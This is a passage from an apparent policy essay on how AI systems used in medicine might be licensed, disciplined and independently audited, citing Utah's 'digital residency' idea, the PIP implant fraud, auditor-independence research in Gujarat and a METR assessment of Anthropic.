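In Bressman's version, a system would have to pass competence tests before it could practise, and would be monitored afterwards. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for high-risk functions, according to Medical Dialogues, while the developer would be liable for lower-risk functions that the system performs by itself. Bressman wants national standards because states, though they license doctors separately, rely on the same exams and accredited schools. Utah's officials list a variant among their long-term options, in which the FDA would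 evaluate the system's training and the state would monitor a "digital residency".

Licensing would combine clinical knowledge with the power to refuse, a power Utah's medical board lacked. Worst Pills, Best Pills (2026), a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen, argues that medical boards rather than commerce departments should make these decisions. Licensing would also make it clearer whom an injured patient can sue.

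The main objection to a licence is that it relies on abilities going together, as they do in doctors, and nobody can assume that they do in a language model. Bressman accepts that passing a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark. A safe licence would therefore have to name the drugs, patients and decisions it covers, which would make it much like an FDA authorisation for a stated use.

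Discipline would also work differently. A careless doctor harms their own patients, but a licensed model could make the same mistake with patients all over the country. Suspending the model would cut off all those patients at once, so a board might hesitate to do it. The threat of suspension would have to make the company more careful, since it can't make the model more careful. And if the company replaces the model every few months, the board must decide whether the new version is the same practitioner.

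According to Medical Economics, Emanuel and three co-authors, including the technology investor Vinod Khosla, argued in August that human correction is likely to make results worse where AI alone is consistently better than people alone. If they are right, a residency would be useful for collecting evidence, but the supervising doctors might not make it safer. The argument applies only if the AI system has been shown to be consistently better at the task, and Doctronic's published results don't show this.

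### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Accreditation can show that an evaluator is competent, but not that it will see the right evidence. In Europe, private bodies certify many medical devices. Governments designate these bodies, but manufacturers choose and pay them. One such body, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, while PIP was filling implants with industrial silicone. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

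Evaluators can be more truthful when the company they evaluate doesn't choose or pay them directly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), they found that these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. AI evaluation could work the same way if developers paid into a common fund and someone else chose the evaluators.

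An evaluator that doesn't depend on a developer's fees still depends on the developer for access. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given it internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

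Despite the redactions, METR could still criticise Anthropic, and it also wrote that month that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But readers can't check the estimate against the best evidence for it, so they have to trust METR. Even if Anthropic had a good reason for the redactions, it is a problem that the company under assessment decided what the public could see. In *Pickett*, by contrast, a court set the terms on which the defence could read TrueAllele's source code. An AI evaluator could similarly give its full report to a regulator, and state publicly whether the redacted evidence makes the conclusion stronger or weaker.

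Some current proposals would make the auditor's access part of the standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance for AI developers, from an audit over a limited period to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A buyer could then see how thorough the audit was. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. The original version would also have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. That defence seems unwise, because a court is the best check on a lenient evaluator. Utah's approach is better. It lets patients sue and requires companies to insure themselves or buy malpractice cover for AI errors, which gives an insurer its own reason to read the evidence.

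A thorough audit of the model could tell the family clinics whether the training data included their test messages and how the developer handles updates, but the clinics' own validators would still have to test whether nurses skim unflagged messages on a busy Monday. A doctor from another practice, with no stake in the savings, could review both sets of evidence and have the authority to stop the launch. For sorting billing questions, the administrator who labelled the 200 messages can decide alone whether the evidence is enough.
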